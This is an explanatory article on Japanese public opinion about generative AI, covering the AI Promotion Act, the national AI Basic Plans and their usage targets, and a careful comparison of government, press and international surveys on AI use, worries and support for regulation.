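# Japanese public opinion on generative AI use and AI regulation

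## What is the government's goal, and how has the public been asked about AI?

Generative AI is software that learns from existing data to produce new text, images, sound, video or program code. Most people encounter it through chatbots such as ChatGPT. Japan's government wants people to use it far more. It says it aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and since 2025 parliament has passed a law and the Cabinet has adopted two national plans to that end. Ministries, newspapers, news agencies and international pollsters have asked people in Japan whether they use generative AI, what they fear from it and whether they want stricter rules. These surveys used quite different methods, which explains some of the differences in their results.

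### Where the AI-friendly goal comes from

The goal began with the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which governs Japan and published its first AI policy paper in spring 2023. According to the party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), its slogan since then has been "the world's most AI-friendly society". The party also says it proposed the AI law that parliament passed in 2025. These party papers are separate from the annual white papers of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (the communications ministry), which report a yearly government survey of generative AI use. From here on, "white paper" means the ministry's.

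In 2025 the government took up the phrase that describes its goal, making Japan the easiest country in the world for AI. By September the phrase was in the title of the first chapter of the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画骨子（たたき台）*, a rough outline of a national AI plan. Asia News Network's *Japanese government's AI Basic Plan to promote use of AI* (2025) reported the outline's wording on 12 September. In her October policy speech, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi promised "the easiest country in the world to develop and utilize AI", as translated in Adnkronos' *Japan Aims to Raise Public AI Use to 80 Pct*. The Cabinet made the goal official on 23 December 2025, when it adopted the first national plan, and repeated it in the second plan on 14 July 2026.

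The Japanese phrase, 世界で最もAIを開発・活用しやすい国, literally means "the country in the world where AI is easiest to develop and use". The official English version, "the most AI-friendly country in the world", sounds more like a description of attitudes than of practical ease. The Japanese covers both companies that build AI and people who use it. Someone might welcome easier use but object to easier development, for instance because of what developers do with personal data.

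Other aims have followed. In its May 2026 paper (the Japanese original, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), is dated 19 May), the Liberal Democratic Party proposed a new national goal, "Structural Transformation toward an AI-Driven Nation". It also wanted to move the debate from "more or less regulation" to "designing trust", meaning a combination of rules, technical controls on AI systems and better public knowledge of AI. In November the news agency Jiji Press (2026) reported in *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* that the government would state in its revised national security documents that it aims to make Japan the leading AI nation after the United States and China.

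### What the AI Promotion Act requires

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, a law to encourage AI research, development and use, on 28 May 2025. Part of it took effect on 4 June and the rest on 1 September. Government translations shorten its official title to "AI Act", but "AI Promotion Act" avoids confusion with the European Union's much stricter law of that name. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reprinted the Cabinet Office's one-page summary of the law in its white paper, *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026). The summary gives two reasons for the law: Japan lags in developing and using AI, and many people in Japan feel anxious about it.

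Most of the duties fall on the government. It must draw up a national plan, the AI Basic Plan, and run an AI Strategic Headquarters, which is headed by the prime minister and includes every minister. It must also issue guidelines consistent with international norms, study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and consider how to respond. Businesses must cooperate with the government's measures, and ministries can give them guidance, advice and information.

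The summary lists no penalties, so a company that ignores the advice would seem to face no fine under the Act. It may still break another law, because the Act applies alongside the Penal Code and the statutes for particular industries. A person who commits fraud with an AI-made voice, for example, is liable for fraud. The guidelines that the Headquarters adopted on 19 December 2025 set out detailed standards of conduct and encourage companies and citizens to take voluntary steps. Lawmakers have put AI-related sanctions in other laws. A 2026 amendment to the privacy law lets organisations pass on personal data without the person's consent if the recipient uses it only for AI development that counts as compiling statistics, and it sets penalties for breaking the conditions.

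The Act has a review clause and may change. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office presented a working group of seven experts to consider amending it. The group is concerned that highly capable AI could seriously endanger life, through misuse or unexpected behavior, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026), a news report based on the meeting papers. In polls taken before any amendment, respondents who ask for stricter rules are therefore asking for more than a light law that relies on cooperation.

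### The AI Basic Plan and its usage targets

Japan's first *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2025) describes a cycle in which people try AI, developers use that experience and the resulting data to build better AI, and people then use AI more. Public anxiety can stop this cycle at its first step. The plan lists errors, discrimination, crime, excessive dependence, violations of privacy and intellectual property, disinformation and cyberattacks, and concedes that these risks "understandably cause public anxiety". The government aims to "dispel public anxiety" through "Trustworthy AI", meaning AI whose transparency, fairness and safety it helps to ensure. The plan also attributes slow adoption partly to people's insufficient understanding of what AI does and what its risks are. Surveys that ask non-users why they don't use AI can test this claim.

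The idea of "trustworthy AI" predates the plan. In 2016 Takaichi, then communications minister, proposed eight principles for AI research to her G7 counterparts, work that contributed to the principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. *Trustworthy AI Is the Goal in the Artificial Intelligence Basic Planx* (Tanabe, 2026) compares the plan with the OECD principles and finds that the plan puts most weight on human-centred values, fairness, robustness and safety. Trustworthiness in this sense is a property that officials and engineers try to give AI systems. Surveys are needed to find out whether people in Japan actually trust those systems.

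Jiji Press' *Japan Aims to Raise Public AI Use to 80 Pct* reported on 6 December 2025 that, in a draft of the plan, the government aimed to raise the share of the public using AI to 50% at first and eventually to 80%, the best-known numerical target. The latest white paper at the time put the share who had ever used generative AI at 26.7%. Neither target appears in the text that the Cabinet adopted later that month, so it is wrong to quote 80% as a target in the plan itself. Both are also missing from two other versions titled "draft AI Basic Plan", the one that the government published (Japan's Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画（案）*) and the one that went to the Headquarters (Japan's Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画（案）*). In the Headquarters' version, the government refers to "almost all citizens" (ほとんどの国民) taking the attitude of trying AI first, and promises "appropriate benchmarks" without naming any.

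The Cabinet intends, in principle, to revise the plan every year, and the first revision came after less than seven months. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) sets a more ambitious aim for the public, a society in which "almost all citizens" of every generation and region use AI routinely, but it still gives no percentage for public use. The Cabinet admitted that Japan's gap with other growing countries in AI use and private investment had widened by 2025. It added concerns about jobs, unclear responsibility when AI acts on its own, and overdependence on AI. It also promised more places where people can get advice when AI harms them and called for continuous review of the AI Promotion Act.

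The government may later attach a number to this goal. 日本時事新聞 reported that a second working group, with six members, is to decide by the end of March 2027 which indicators the government will track and how. The government expects to have a third plan around June 2027. The choice of indicator matters because the usage rate in the white papers is the share of respondents who use, or have ever used, at least one generative AI service, so a person who tried a chatbot once counts the same as one who uses it every day. Even a usage rate of 80% would not show how many people use AI "routinely", which is the second plan's goal.

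### How pollsters reach people, and whom they miss

The government has also asked for opinions directly through public comment, in which anyone may write in about a draft. It allowed less than a week for comments on the second plan. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, complained in its submission, *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026), that this was too short even for industry to respond, and asked for about a month. Public comment attracts organisations and people with strong views, and it cannot show how common a view is. Measuring that requires a survey, and the surveys in the following sections are mostly of four types.

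An **online panel survey** goes to people who have signed up with a research company to answer questionnaires, usually for points or small payments. It is cheap and fast and can include many questions. It misses people who would never join a panel and people who are not online, who in Japan are mostly older. This is a weakness for surveys about AI because people who are comfortable filling in web forms are probably also more likely to have tried a chatbot. Researchers can weight the answers so that each age group counts in proportion to its share of the population, but the 75-year-olds on a panel may still be unlike most 75-year-olds.

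Many online surveys also use equal quotas, taking the same number of people from each age group. The secretariat of a government consumer panel did this in February 2026. After a preliminary survey of 30,001 people, it questioned 1,442 users of generative AI, with 103 male and 103 female users in each of seven age groups from teenagers to people of 70 and over, according to *10代中心 55％に利用者急増 内閣府消費者委員会生成AI調査* (2026). Equal quotas are good for comparing the young with the old, but they can distort the overall figure. If a country has one million young people, of whom 80% use AI, and three million old people, of whom 20% do, the true rate is 35%, but a sample with equal numbers of each gives 50% unless the researchers weight it. Japan has far more people over 70 than teenagers, so an unweighted sample of this kind would also overstate AI use there whenever the young use AI more. Everyone in the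 consumer survey's main sample already used generative AI, so it shows only the views of users.

For a **postal survey**, pollsters usually draw names at random from voters' or residents' registers and mail them a paper form. This reaches people who are not online and gives respondents time to think. People who don't return the form tend to be younger, busier or less interested in the subject, so these groups are underrepresented. Voters' registers also leave out foreign residents and anyone under 18. Fieldwork takes weeks, which is a long time for a subject changing as quickly as AI.

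**Telephone polls** are the usual choice of news organisations that want results within days. Interviewers call numbers that a computer generates at random. The sample misses people who don't answer unknown callers, and it leans heavily towards older people if the pollster calls only landlines. Questions must be short because respondents can't keep a long list, such as twelve AI risks, in mind over the telephone.

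In **face-to-face interviews**, an interviewer visits people at home. This works well for long questionnaires and for people who have trouble reading a form, but it misses residents of apartment blocks with locked entrances and people who are rarely home, such as young people who live alone and work late. Some respondents also give a stranger the answer that seems more respectable, which could mean sounding more cautious about AI, or more up to date, than they are.

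The wording of a question can shift results as much as the sample does. People tend to agree with statements in surveys, especially when a statement mentions a benefit but no drawback. "Rules are needed to prevent crimes that use AI" would get broad agreement in almost any country, and more than "The government should restrict AI even if useful services arrive later," though journalists could report agreement with either as support for regulation. Letting respondents tick every worry that applies yields higher percentages than asking for their single greatest worry, and it picks up worries they might never have mentioned unprompted.

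Analysts can also raise a figure after a survey by combining answers. Japanese questionnaires often offer a mild option, "if anything, I agree", and reports commonly merge it with firm agreement. The Cabinet Office's papers on AI use at work, which draw on a web survey of 96,156 employed people, also combine answers. 日本時事新聞 explains that the rate for each industry includes both people whose employer had introduced generative AI throughout the company and those whose employer was only testing it.

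### The years in the white papers

Japan's fiscal year runs from 1 April to 31 March and is named after the calendar year in which it begins. Each white paper comes out in the summer and reports a survey from the previous fiscal year, so the white paper's year is one later than the survey's.

| White paper | Survey year | Period that the survey year covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 edition | Fiscal 2023 | April 2023 to March 2024 |
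| 2025 edition | Fiscal 2024 | April 2024 to March 2025 |
| 2026 edition | Fiscal 2025 | April 2025 to March 2026 |

The ministry's titles add a third number, the year of the emperor's reign, so the 2026 edition is labeled 令和8年版 ("Reiwa 8 edition"). When a newspaper gives a usage rate for "2025", it may mean the year of the edition or the year of the survey, and the two readings are a year apart. The AI Promotion Act and the first AI Basic Plan both date from fiscal 2025. The second plan dates from fiscal 2026, which no white paper has covered yet.

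## How many people in Japan use generative AI, and why fewer than elsewhere?

In early 2026, 58.8% of the people the communications ministry (総務省) surveyed in Japan had used at least one generative AI service, at work or in daily life, up from 9.1% in the fiscal 2023 survey. The ministry asks the same question in the United States, Germany and China, and Japan has had the lowest share every year. The latest figures come from *個人におけるAI利用*, the chapter on personal use in the ministry's 2026 white paper.

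| Usage rate | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9.1% | 26.7% | 58.8% |
| United States | 46.3% | 68.8% | 75.6% |
| Germany | 34.6% | 59.2% | 75.6% |
| China | 56.3% | 81.2% | 93.6% |

Japan's rate rose by 32.1 points in the last of these years, more than any other country's. Most of the growth came from text services such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which 55.0% of respondents in Japan had used, up from 24.0% a year earlier. Only 16.3% had made images or video with AI, compared with 41.0% in the United States, 47.6% in Germany and 55.8% in China.

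### What the 58.8% measures

The ministry ran the fiscal 2025 survey through online panels in January and February 2026, with 1,236 people in Japan and 624 in each of the other countries. The survey used equal quotas, and according to the ministry's overview of the 2026 white paper, the Japanese sample had 206 people in each of six age groups, ranging from 15–19 to 60–69. The ministry left out people under 15 or over 69 because the panels had too few of them.

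The latest survey added 15 to 19-year-olds, whereas both earlier surveys began at age 20. Since 91.7% of these teenagers had used generative AI, including them raised the overall rate. The comparable rate for people aged 20 and over was 52.2%, nearly double the previous year's 26.7%. About a fifth of the reported rise came from the change in the sample.

The other three samples changed in the same way. Because every age group counts equally, averaging the five groups other than teenagers corrects for this, giving 74.4% for the United States, 71.1% for Germany and 93.1% for China. The gap between Japan and the United States is then 22 points instead of 17, down from 42 a year earlier.

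More teenagers have used generative AI in Japan than in the United States (81.7%), and Japan is not far behind Germany (98.1%) and China (96.2%) in this age group. Japan's gap with the United States and Germany is widest among people in their thirties, with 56.3% having used it in Japan, 87.5% in the United States and 88.5% in Germany. The gap is nearly as wide among people in their forties but narrower among those in their sixties, with 33.5% having used it in Japan, 51.0% in the United States and 45.2% in Germany. Japan's lower overall use than in those two countries is therefore due more to people in their thirties and forties than to people in their sixties.

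### Reweighting the figure by age

The 58.8% is the plain average of the six age groups:

(91.7 + 78.2 + 56.3 + 49.0 + 44.2 + 33.5) ÷ 6 = 58.8

This gives the teenagers too much weight. Their group spans five years of age and the others span ten, yet every group makes up a sixth of the sample. Japan also has many more people in their fifties than in their twenties. The table below shows each group's usage rate multiplied by its approximate population.

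| Age | Usage rate | Population (millions, approximate) | Implied users (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 91.7% | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 20–29 | 78.2% | 13 | 10.2 |
| 30–39 | 56.3% | 13 | 7.3 |
| 40–49 | 49.0% | 16 | 7.8 |
| 50–59 | 44.2% | 18 | 8.0 |
| 60–69 | 33.5% | 15 | 5.0 |
| Total | | 80.5 | 43.3 |

Dividing 43.3 by 80.5 gives about 54%. Rounding has little effect, since adding a million people to any one group changes the result by less than half a percentage point.

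Leaving out people over 69 matters more. There are about 29 million of them, more than a quarter of everyone aged 15 and over, and many aren't online. In the ministry's 2025 household survey of communications use, which it sends out by post, 71.9% of people in their seventies and 37.1% of those aged 80 and over used the internet. If those internet users had tried AI at the same rate as panel members in their sixties, which is probably a generous assumption, about 24% of people in their seventies and 12% of those aged 80 and over would have tried it. The rate for everyone aged 15 and over would then be about 45%. If nobody over 69 had tried AI, it would be 40%.

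A better estimate from the same data is therefore that 40% to 45% of people in Japan have used generative AI. The figure of six in ten is misleading, and even the lower estimate assumes that panel members are typical of their age group.

### How often people use it

Among users in Japan, 29.9% told the ministry they use these services almost every day and another 35.5% at least once a week, while 5.1% hadn't used them in the past year. Near-daily use is more common among users in the other countries, at 47.9% in the United States, 45.5% in Germany and 42.5% in China.

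Answers to the two questions together show that about 38% of all respondents in Japan use generative AI at least weekly and about 18% use it almost every day. These are the figures to compare with the second plan's goal of routine use, but they probably overstate use in the whole population because they come from the same equal-quota sample.

The most common reason people in Japan give for using generative AI is that it is free or cheap. 53.9% of users gave this reason, compared with 42.8% who said it saves time and effort. Some may stop using it if prices rise. In a February 2026 survey of AI users by the Consumer Commission, a government panel on consumer issues, more than half said they would stop using a free service if it began to charge.

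### Why other surveys give different figures

Of the 30,001 people whom the Consumer Commission screened for its survey, 55% had used generative AI, 29% knew of it but hadn't used it, and 16% didn't know of it, according to *10代中心 55％に利用者急増 内閣府消費者委員会生成AI調査*. The 55% is close to the white paper's figure, and the methods were similar. Both surveys questioned people online in the same winter and counted anyone who had ever used generative AI. The Commission's screening was open to anyone aged 10 or over. Its result can't confirm the white paper's rate for the whole population, because both surveys miss people who are offline.

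Jiji Press got a much lower figure from interviews. Over four days from 12 June 2026, interviewers approached 2,000 people aged 18 or older and got valid answers from 57.1%. Jiji Press' English-language report *1 in 4 Believes AI Could Replace Friends, Family* (2026) states that 30.8% "use generative AI, such as ChatGPT" and 67.8% do not. The white paper's rate includes people who tried AI once and gave up, and they might well tell an interviewer that they don't use it. The next table compares Jiji's rates with the white paper's and adds the share of each age group that uses AI at least weekly, calculated from the white paper's figures.

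| Age | White paper: ever used | White paper: use at least weekly | Jiji: "use" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 (Jiji: 18–29) | 78.2% | 54% | 53.3% |
| 30–39 | 56.3% | 37% | 56.2% |
| 40–49 | 49.0% | 32% | 47.4% |
| 50–59 | 44.2% | 25% | 27.4% |
| 60–69 | 33.5% | 16% | 21.9% |

Jiji's rates almost match the white paper's "ever used" rates for people in their thirties and forties, but are closer to its weekly-use rates for people in their twenties, fifties and sixties. The wording could explain part of this if many people in those groups have tried AI without making a habit of it. Among older people, another likely cause is that the online panel leans towards those at ease with computers. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since each of Jiji's age groups had perhaps one or two hundred people.

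Jiji also interviewed people over 69, whom the ministry didn't survey. With the approximate populations used above, an overall rate of 30.8% would mean that only around 5% of people aged 70 and over use generative AI. This rough inference suggests that much of the gap between 58.8% and 30.8% comes from that age group.

The figures for teenagers are harder to reconcile. In November and December 2025, the government's Children and Families Agency surveyed 5,000 people aged 10 to 17 and got valid answers from more than 60% of them. Its annual survey of children's internet use included generative AI for the first time. *46 Pct of Japanese High School Students Use Generative AI* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that, among internet users, 46.2% of high school students, 30.8% of junior high school students and 8.6% of elementary school pupils aged 10 or over had used it. Leaving out children who don't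 use the internet hardly affects these figures, because 99.0% of those aged 10 to 17 are internet users.

The white paper's figure of 91.7% for 15 to 19-year-olds is about twice the 46.2% of high school students who had used AI. Its age group includes 18 and 19-year-olds who have left school and may use AI more, but they could explain only part of the difference. High school covers roughly three of the five years, so even if every older teenager had used AI, the rate for the group would be about 68%. The rest of the difference is probably because teenagers who join survey panels are unusual. With 68% in place of 91.7%, the white paper's overall figure would have been about 55%.

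Online panels seem to produce high figures in other countries too. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) in June. Its main result, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026), is that 49% of American adults use chatbots. In the white paper, 65.4% of respondents in the United States had used a text service and 75.6% had used some kind of generative AI. Pew's figure is 18 points above Jiji's for Japan, and the white paper's gap is similar, at 17 points. Pew and Jiji asked different questions, so the match may be a coincidence, but Japan is behind the United States in both comparisons.

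### Why non-users don't use it

The white papers can be used to test the government's claim that poor understanding of AI holds back adoption. The ministry asks people who have never used an AI text service why not, and lets them give more than one reason. The fiscal 2024 column below comes from the AI section of the 2025 white paper, 総務省's *AIの爆発的な進展の動向* (2025).

| Reason for not using text AI | Japan, fiscal 2024 | Japan, fiscal 2025 | United States, fiscal 2025 | Germany, fiscal 2025 |
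|---|---|---|---|---|
| No need for it in my life or work | 40.4% | 42.4% | 47.7% | 50.9% |
| Don't know how to use it | 38.6% | 38.8% | 18.5% | 16.5% |
| No attractive service | 18.3% | 12.9% | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| Worries about leaks, security or safety | 3.8% | 10.4% | 19.9% | 16.0% |
| Worries about quality | 3.7% | 6.5% | 13.4% | 14.2% |

A larger share of people in Japan than in the United States or Germany don't know how to use AI. The gap is wider among all respondents than among non-users alone, because Japan also has more non-users. In Japan, 45.0% of respondents had never used text AI, and 38.8% of those didn't know how, which is about 17% of all respondents. The equivalent figure is about 6% in both the United States and Germany. The countries differ less in the share of respondents who see no need for AI, which is about 19% in Japan and 17% in each of the other two.

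The share of people who say they don't know how to use text AI is 11 or 12 points higher in Japan. That is about as large as Japan's shortfall in use, which is 10 points against the United States and 11 against Germany. The comparison is rough, because people could give several reasons and someone with no interest in AI might also say they don't know how it works. But it supports the government's diagnosis, at least if "understanding" means practical skill. Fear explains little of the gap, since security worries kept about 5% of all respondents in Japan away from text AI, no more than in Germany and slightly fewer than in the United States.

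Those worries did become more common among Japanese non-users, rising from 3.8% to 10.4% in a year. This may be because the people who were easiest to persuade had started using AI by then, so the remaining non-users were warier. As a share of all respondents, the rise was much smaller, from about 3% to 5%.

Employers may be part of the reason so many people don't know how to use generative AI. The ministry also surveyed managers in the same four countries. Among those whose companies were making an organised effort to change their work with generative AI, 39.9% in Japan said the company offered ways to learn the necessary skills, compared with 62.7% in the United States, 60.4% in Germany and 71.7% in China. A lack of training at work would fit with the wide gap among people in their thirties and forties, but this is conjecture, because the ministry didn't ask individuals whether their employer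 had trained them.

### Does non-use mean opposition?

The ministry has long seen many non-users as potential users. In the 2024 white paper, when the usage rate was 9.1%, it noted that about 70% of respondents were open to using AI in future for purposes such as looking things up or getting health advice. It concluded that there was latent demand, as Jiji Press' *生成AI、企業の47%利用 欧米と開き* (2024) reported. Usage has grown since then, which fits that conclusion. In 2026 the ministry similarly argued that more people may take up AI once they learn of its benefits and of specific uses whose risks are properly managed.

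Its evidence is a question that asked users and non-users about eleven purposes, from translation to casual conversation, with six possible answers for each, including "no need to use it" and "don't want to use it". The share who didn't want to use AI ranged from 10.0% for translation to 17.2% for casual conversation. Non-users made up 41.2% of the sample, so for each purpose at least 58% of them didn't choose "don't want to use it", even if everyone who did was a non-user. Many other non-users can hardly oppose generative AI because they haven't heard of it. In the Consumer Commission's screening, this was true of more than a third of people who had never used it.

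The drop in outright refusals doesn't prove that attitudes have softened, because the ministry changed the answer options. The fiscal 2024 survey let people say they were "reluctant" to use AI, but didn't offer "no need" as an answer. Between 10.2% and 21.8% said they were reluctant, on top of the 14.1% to 24.7% who didn't want to use it. In the newer survey, between 14.4% and 36.7% chose "no need", depending on the purpose. "No need" is a polite way to turn something down, so some people who would previously have called themselves reluctant may have chosen it.

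Using AI doesn't prove that people approve of it either. In the year when the usage rate more than doubled, the share of respondents who saw a risk in AI rose on every item the ministry had asked about before. Much of the potential demand is also conditional. In fiscal 2025, between 15.8% and 28.1% would consider using AI "depending on the conditions". The question didn't specify the conditions, which for some people could include stricter rules.

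## Do people in Japan want AI regulated more strictly?

Most probably do, although the best-known figure dates from April 2023, when 69.4% of respondents to a Kyodo News poll said they wanted stricter regulation of AI development. In a 2024 survey of 47 countries, Japan tied for the lowest share of people who thought existing AI rules were adequate, at 23%. Both surveys predate the AI Promotion Act. Support for stricter rules does not necessarily mean that people want less AI. People in Japan worry less about AI than people in most other countries polled, and very few of those who use it plan to stop.

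### The 2023 Kyodo poll

Kyodo telephoned people for a general political poll on the last weekend of April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. The Japan Times reported that 426 households answered by landline and 620 people by mobile phone. A random sample of 1,046 has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so chance can't explain a majority of this size. But landline respondents are older, and older people in Japan worry more about AI, so the true figure may have been somewhat lower unless Kyodo corrected for age.

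Kyodo asked about the development of AI, so someone who wanted tighter control of AI companies could still have been content with the rules for ordinary users. Few respondents could draw on experience, since only 9.1% of people in the communications ministry's survey for that fiscal year had used generative AI. Most people knew chatbots from the news, which at the time included fears about unauthorised collection of personal data. Japan also had no AI law yet, so it isn't clear what baseline respondents had in mind when they were asked about stricter rules.

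In March 2026, *AI Pessimism in Japan*, an essay published by the private Sasakawa Peace Foundation, still relied on the Kyodo poll for its figure that around 70% of the population "favors" stricter regulation of AI development. By then, the usage rate had reached 58.8% and the AI Promotion Act was fully in force. People may well hold the same view today, but a three-year-old poll can't show that they do.

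### Do people think current law is enough?

More recently, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG asked people in 47 countries whether AI regulation was necessary, and 70% agreed. A majority agreed in every country except India, with shares ranging from 57% to 86%, according to their report *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). At least 57% of respondents in Japan therefore thought regulation necessary. This is a weaker demand than the one in Kyodo's poll, because people who are satisfied with the existing rules can also agree with it.

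Respondents also rated four statements about the rules already in place: that regulation of AI is adequate, that current law helps make AI safe, that governance processes protect against problems, and that there are enough safeguards for them to feel comfortable. The table gives the combined results.

| Current rules and safeguards are adequate | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 23% | 27% | 50% |
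| United States | 29% | 17% | 54% |
| Germany | 33% | 22% | 45% |
| South Korea | 37% | 25% | 38% |
| China | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| All 47 countries | 43% | 19% | 38% |

Only Finland and New Zealand had as low a share of people who agreed that the rules were adequate as Japan, but in eight countries, including the United States, a larger share disagreed. Japan stands out for its share of neutral respondents, which only the Slovak Republic exceeded, by one point. Half of the Japanese sample thought the rules inadequate and another quarter were neutral, so it would be wrong to report that 77% were dissatisfied.

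Few respondents can have been judging particular laws, because 83% across all countries weren't aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI where they lived. In Japan, fewer than 17% were aware of one. Some of the dissatisfaction may reflect an impression that nobody is overseeing AI. If so, the government could reduce it by publicising the AI Promotion Act, without making any rule stricter. But people who learn that the Act relies on cooperation might become less satisfied, and the survey was conducted too early to show which would happen.

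"Regulation" can also mean something other than a law like the European Union's. In the whole sample, about three in four people supported international laws, with support of at least 60% in every country, including Japan. About seven in ten supported regulation shared between industry, government and existing regulators, which is fairly close to what the Japanese government already does.

### Whom do people trust to regulate AI?

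The Pew Research Center telephoned adults in Japan in early 2025, before parliament passed the Act, as part of a 25-country survey. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports how much respondents trusted each of four governments or organisations to regulate AI effectively.

| Trust to regulate AI, respondents in Japan | A lot or some | Not much or none | Not sure |
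|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 41% | 39% | 21% |
| European Union | 43% | 21% | 37% |
| United States | 41% | 32% | 27% |
| China | 7% | 73% | 20% |

The share of people in Japan who trusted their own country to regulate AI was well below the 25-country median of 55%, and only 7% trusted it "a lot". About as many trusted the European Union, and far fewer distrusted it. Among those who gave an opinion, about two-thirds trusted the EU and about half trusted Japan.

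These answers may have more to do with the EU's reputation than with its strict AI law. Poushter and colleagues found that trust in a regulator closely follows people's general view of it. The United States, which has no comparable law, also scored slightly higher than Japan among people with an opinion. More than a third of respondents in Japan weren't sure about the EU, a larger share than in any other country surveyed.

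People who doubt that officials can regulate AI effectively don't necessarily want stricter rules. Some might want tougher laws, while others might expect those to fail too. Trust is also lower among the people most likely to want protection. In Japan, 32% of people who were mainly concerned about AI trusted the country to regulate it, compared with 52% of those who were mainly excited.

### Is Japan optimistic or pessimistic about AI?

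In early 2026, two writers came to opposite conclusions about the Japanese public. *Japan’s AI optimism translates into AI-friendly policies* (Mikitani, 2026) described "marked optimism". Hiroshi Mikitani heads Rakuten, an internet and mobile phone company that builds its own language models and stands to gain from light regulation. Two months later, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation essay described Japanese opinion as "strikingly pessimistic".

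Mikitani and the foundation's author seem to have used the same survey, the 2024 edition of an annual poll by the research company Ipsos. Both refer to 32 countries, whereas the 2025 edition covered 30, according to Stanford HAI's annual review of AI, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Mikitani used the questions about fear, which found that only a quarter of people in Japan felt anxious about AI's effect on their lives, the lowest share in any country surveyed, and that about one in ten thought it would make the future worse. The foundation's author relied mainly on questions about benefits, where respondents in Japan showed little confidence that AI would improve their lives or society.

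Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* (2026) has the same pattern, with 47% of people in Japan excited about AI and 31% nervous. It describes Japan as "different again" from its neighbours.

| Country, 2026 | Excited | Nervous | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 79% | 63% | 142 |
| Thailand | 77% | 61% | 138 |
| Malaysia | 71% | 53% | 124 |
| Singapore | 61% | 58% | 119 |
| New Zealand | 40% | 65% | 105 |
| Australia | 36% | 67% | 103 |
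| Japan | 47% | 31% | 78 |

Excitement and nervousness are separate answers, so a person can report both or neither. In India the two shares add up to 142%, so at least 42% of people were both. In Japan they add up to 78%, so at least 22% were neither. This resolves the contradiction, because Japan has fewer people who are excited about AI than most of these countries and also fewer who are nervous about it.

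Japan's 47% is far below the share in China (83%) or South Korea (74%) but above Australia's and New Zealand's. The foundation's author acknowledges that Japan resembles several Western countries and looks pessimistic mainly when compared with the rest of Asia.

Other surveys give little support to describing people in Japan as either strikingly pessimistic or markedly optimistic about AI. In Pew's survey, 55% of people in Japan were equally concerned and excited (the median for the 25 countries was 42%), 28% were more concerned than excited (median 34%), and 16% were more excited than concerned (median 16%). In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 41% of respondents in Japan thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, slightly above the 38% average for advanced economies.

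Part of the pattern may come from how people answer surveys. Large shares of Japanese respondents also answered "neutral" or "not sure" on regulation, and a habit of choosing the middle option would lower both hope and fear in Ipsos' results. International comparisons can't distinguish this habit from real indifference. Comparisons within Japan are more reliable, and they show a large difference by age. Pew found that 38% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of those aged 35 to 49 and 14% of those under 35.

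#### Testing the explanations

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation essay suggests three causes of pessimism: a gloomy view of the economy, low trust in authorities and little experience of AI. Economic gloom could explain why few people expect AI to improve jobs or growth, but it explains worry about AI less convincingly. The essay cites research from 2017 in which younger workers were more afraid of losing their jobs to AI, yet in Pew's results young adults were the least concerned about AI in general.

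Distrust is a better-supported explanation. Trust in the government to regulate AI is low in Japan, and it is lowest among people who are worried about AI. But worry could instead cause the distrust, if worried people conclude that the government isn't doing enough. Distrust also doesn't seem to produce alarm on its own. Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI about as much as people in Japan did (44%), but 50% of Americans were mainly concerned about AI.

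The essay relied on figures from when few people in Japan had used generative AI. If inexperience had caused the pessimism, the jump in use since then should have eased it, but in the white papers people saw more risks as use grew. Ipsos' results may show a similar trend. If Mikitani's "quarter" and the 31% from 2026 are answers to the same question, nervousness rose by about six points in two years. It is still far below the average of 52% across the 30 countries in the 2025 edition.

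Mikitani attributes the low anxiety to Japan's long history of working with machines, which he says makes it easy to imagine AI as a helper. He offers no direct evidence, and older people, who have lived through more of that history, are the most worried. This counts only weakly against his explanation, because older people are more worried in most countries.

Before the AI Promotion Act, only 23% thought the rules and safeguards were adequate, which makes his argument about policy even weaker. He attributes Japan's light regulation to public optimism and approves of the Act because it has no strict rules or penalties. Low anxiety may have made a light law easier to pass, but that doesn't mean people asked for one.

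### Do people who want rules want less AI?

Many people who want AI regulated don't think its risks outweigh its benefits. Across the 47 countries in the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 70% of people thought AI regulation was necessary, but only 32% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Even if everyone in the second group wanted regulation, at least 38% of the sample wanted it without holding that view.

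The researchers also found that people who considered the rules adequate were more likely to trust AI (a correlation of 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match), to accept it (0.64) and to use it (0.45). They concluded that effective regulation matters for adoption. If they are right, stricter rules could help the Japanese government reach its goal of wider use. But the correlations may also arise because people who like AI assume that somebody is keeping it safe.

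The best evidence on how much AI the Japanese public wants comes from people who already use it. In February 2026, the Consumer Commission asked 1,442 users of generative AI how they intended to use it in future.

| Intended use | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Use it actively, at work and in daily life | 17.9% |
| Use it widely, but avoid using it too much | 31.8% |
| Use it cautiously, after checking safety and risks | 26.8% |
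| Keep use to a minimum | 11.7% |
| Stop using it | 1.4% |
| Undecided | 10.4% |

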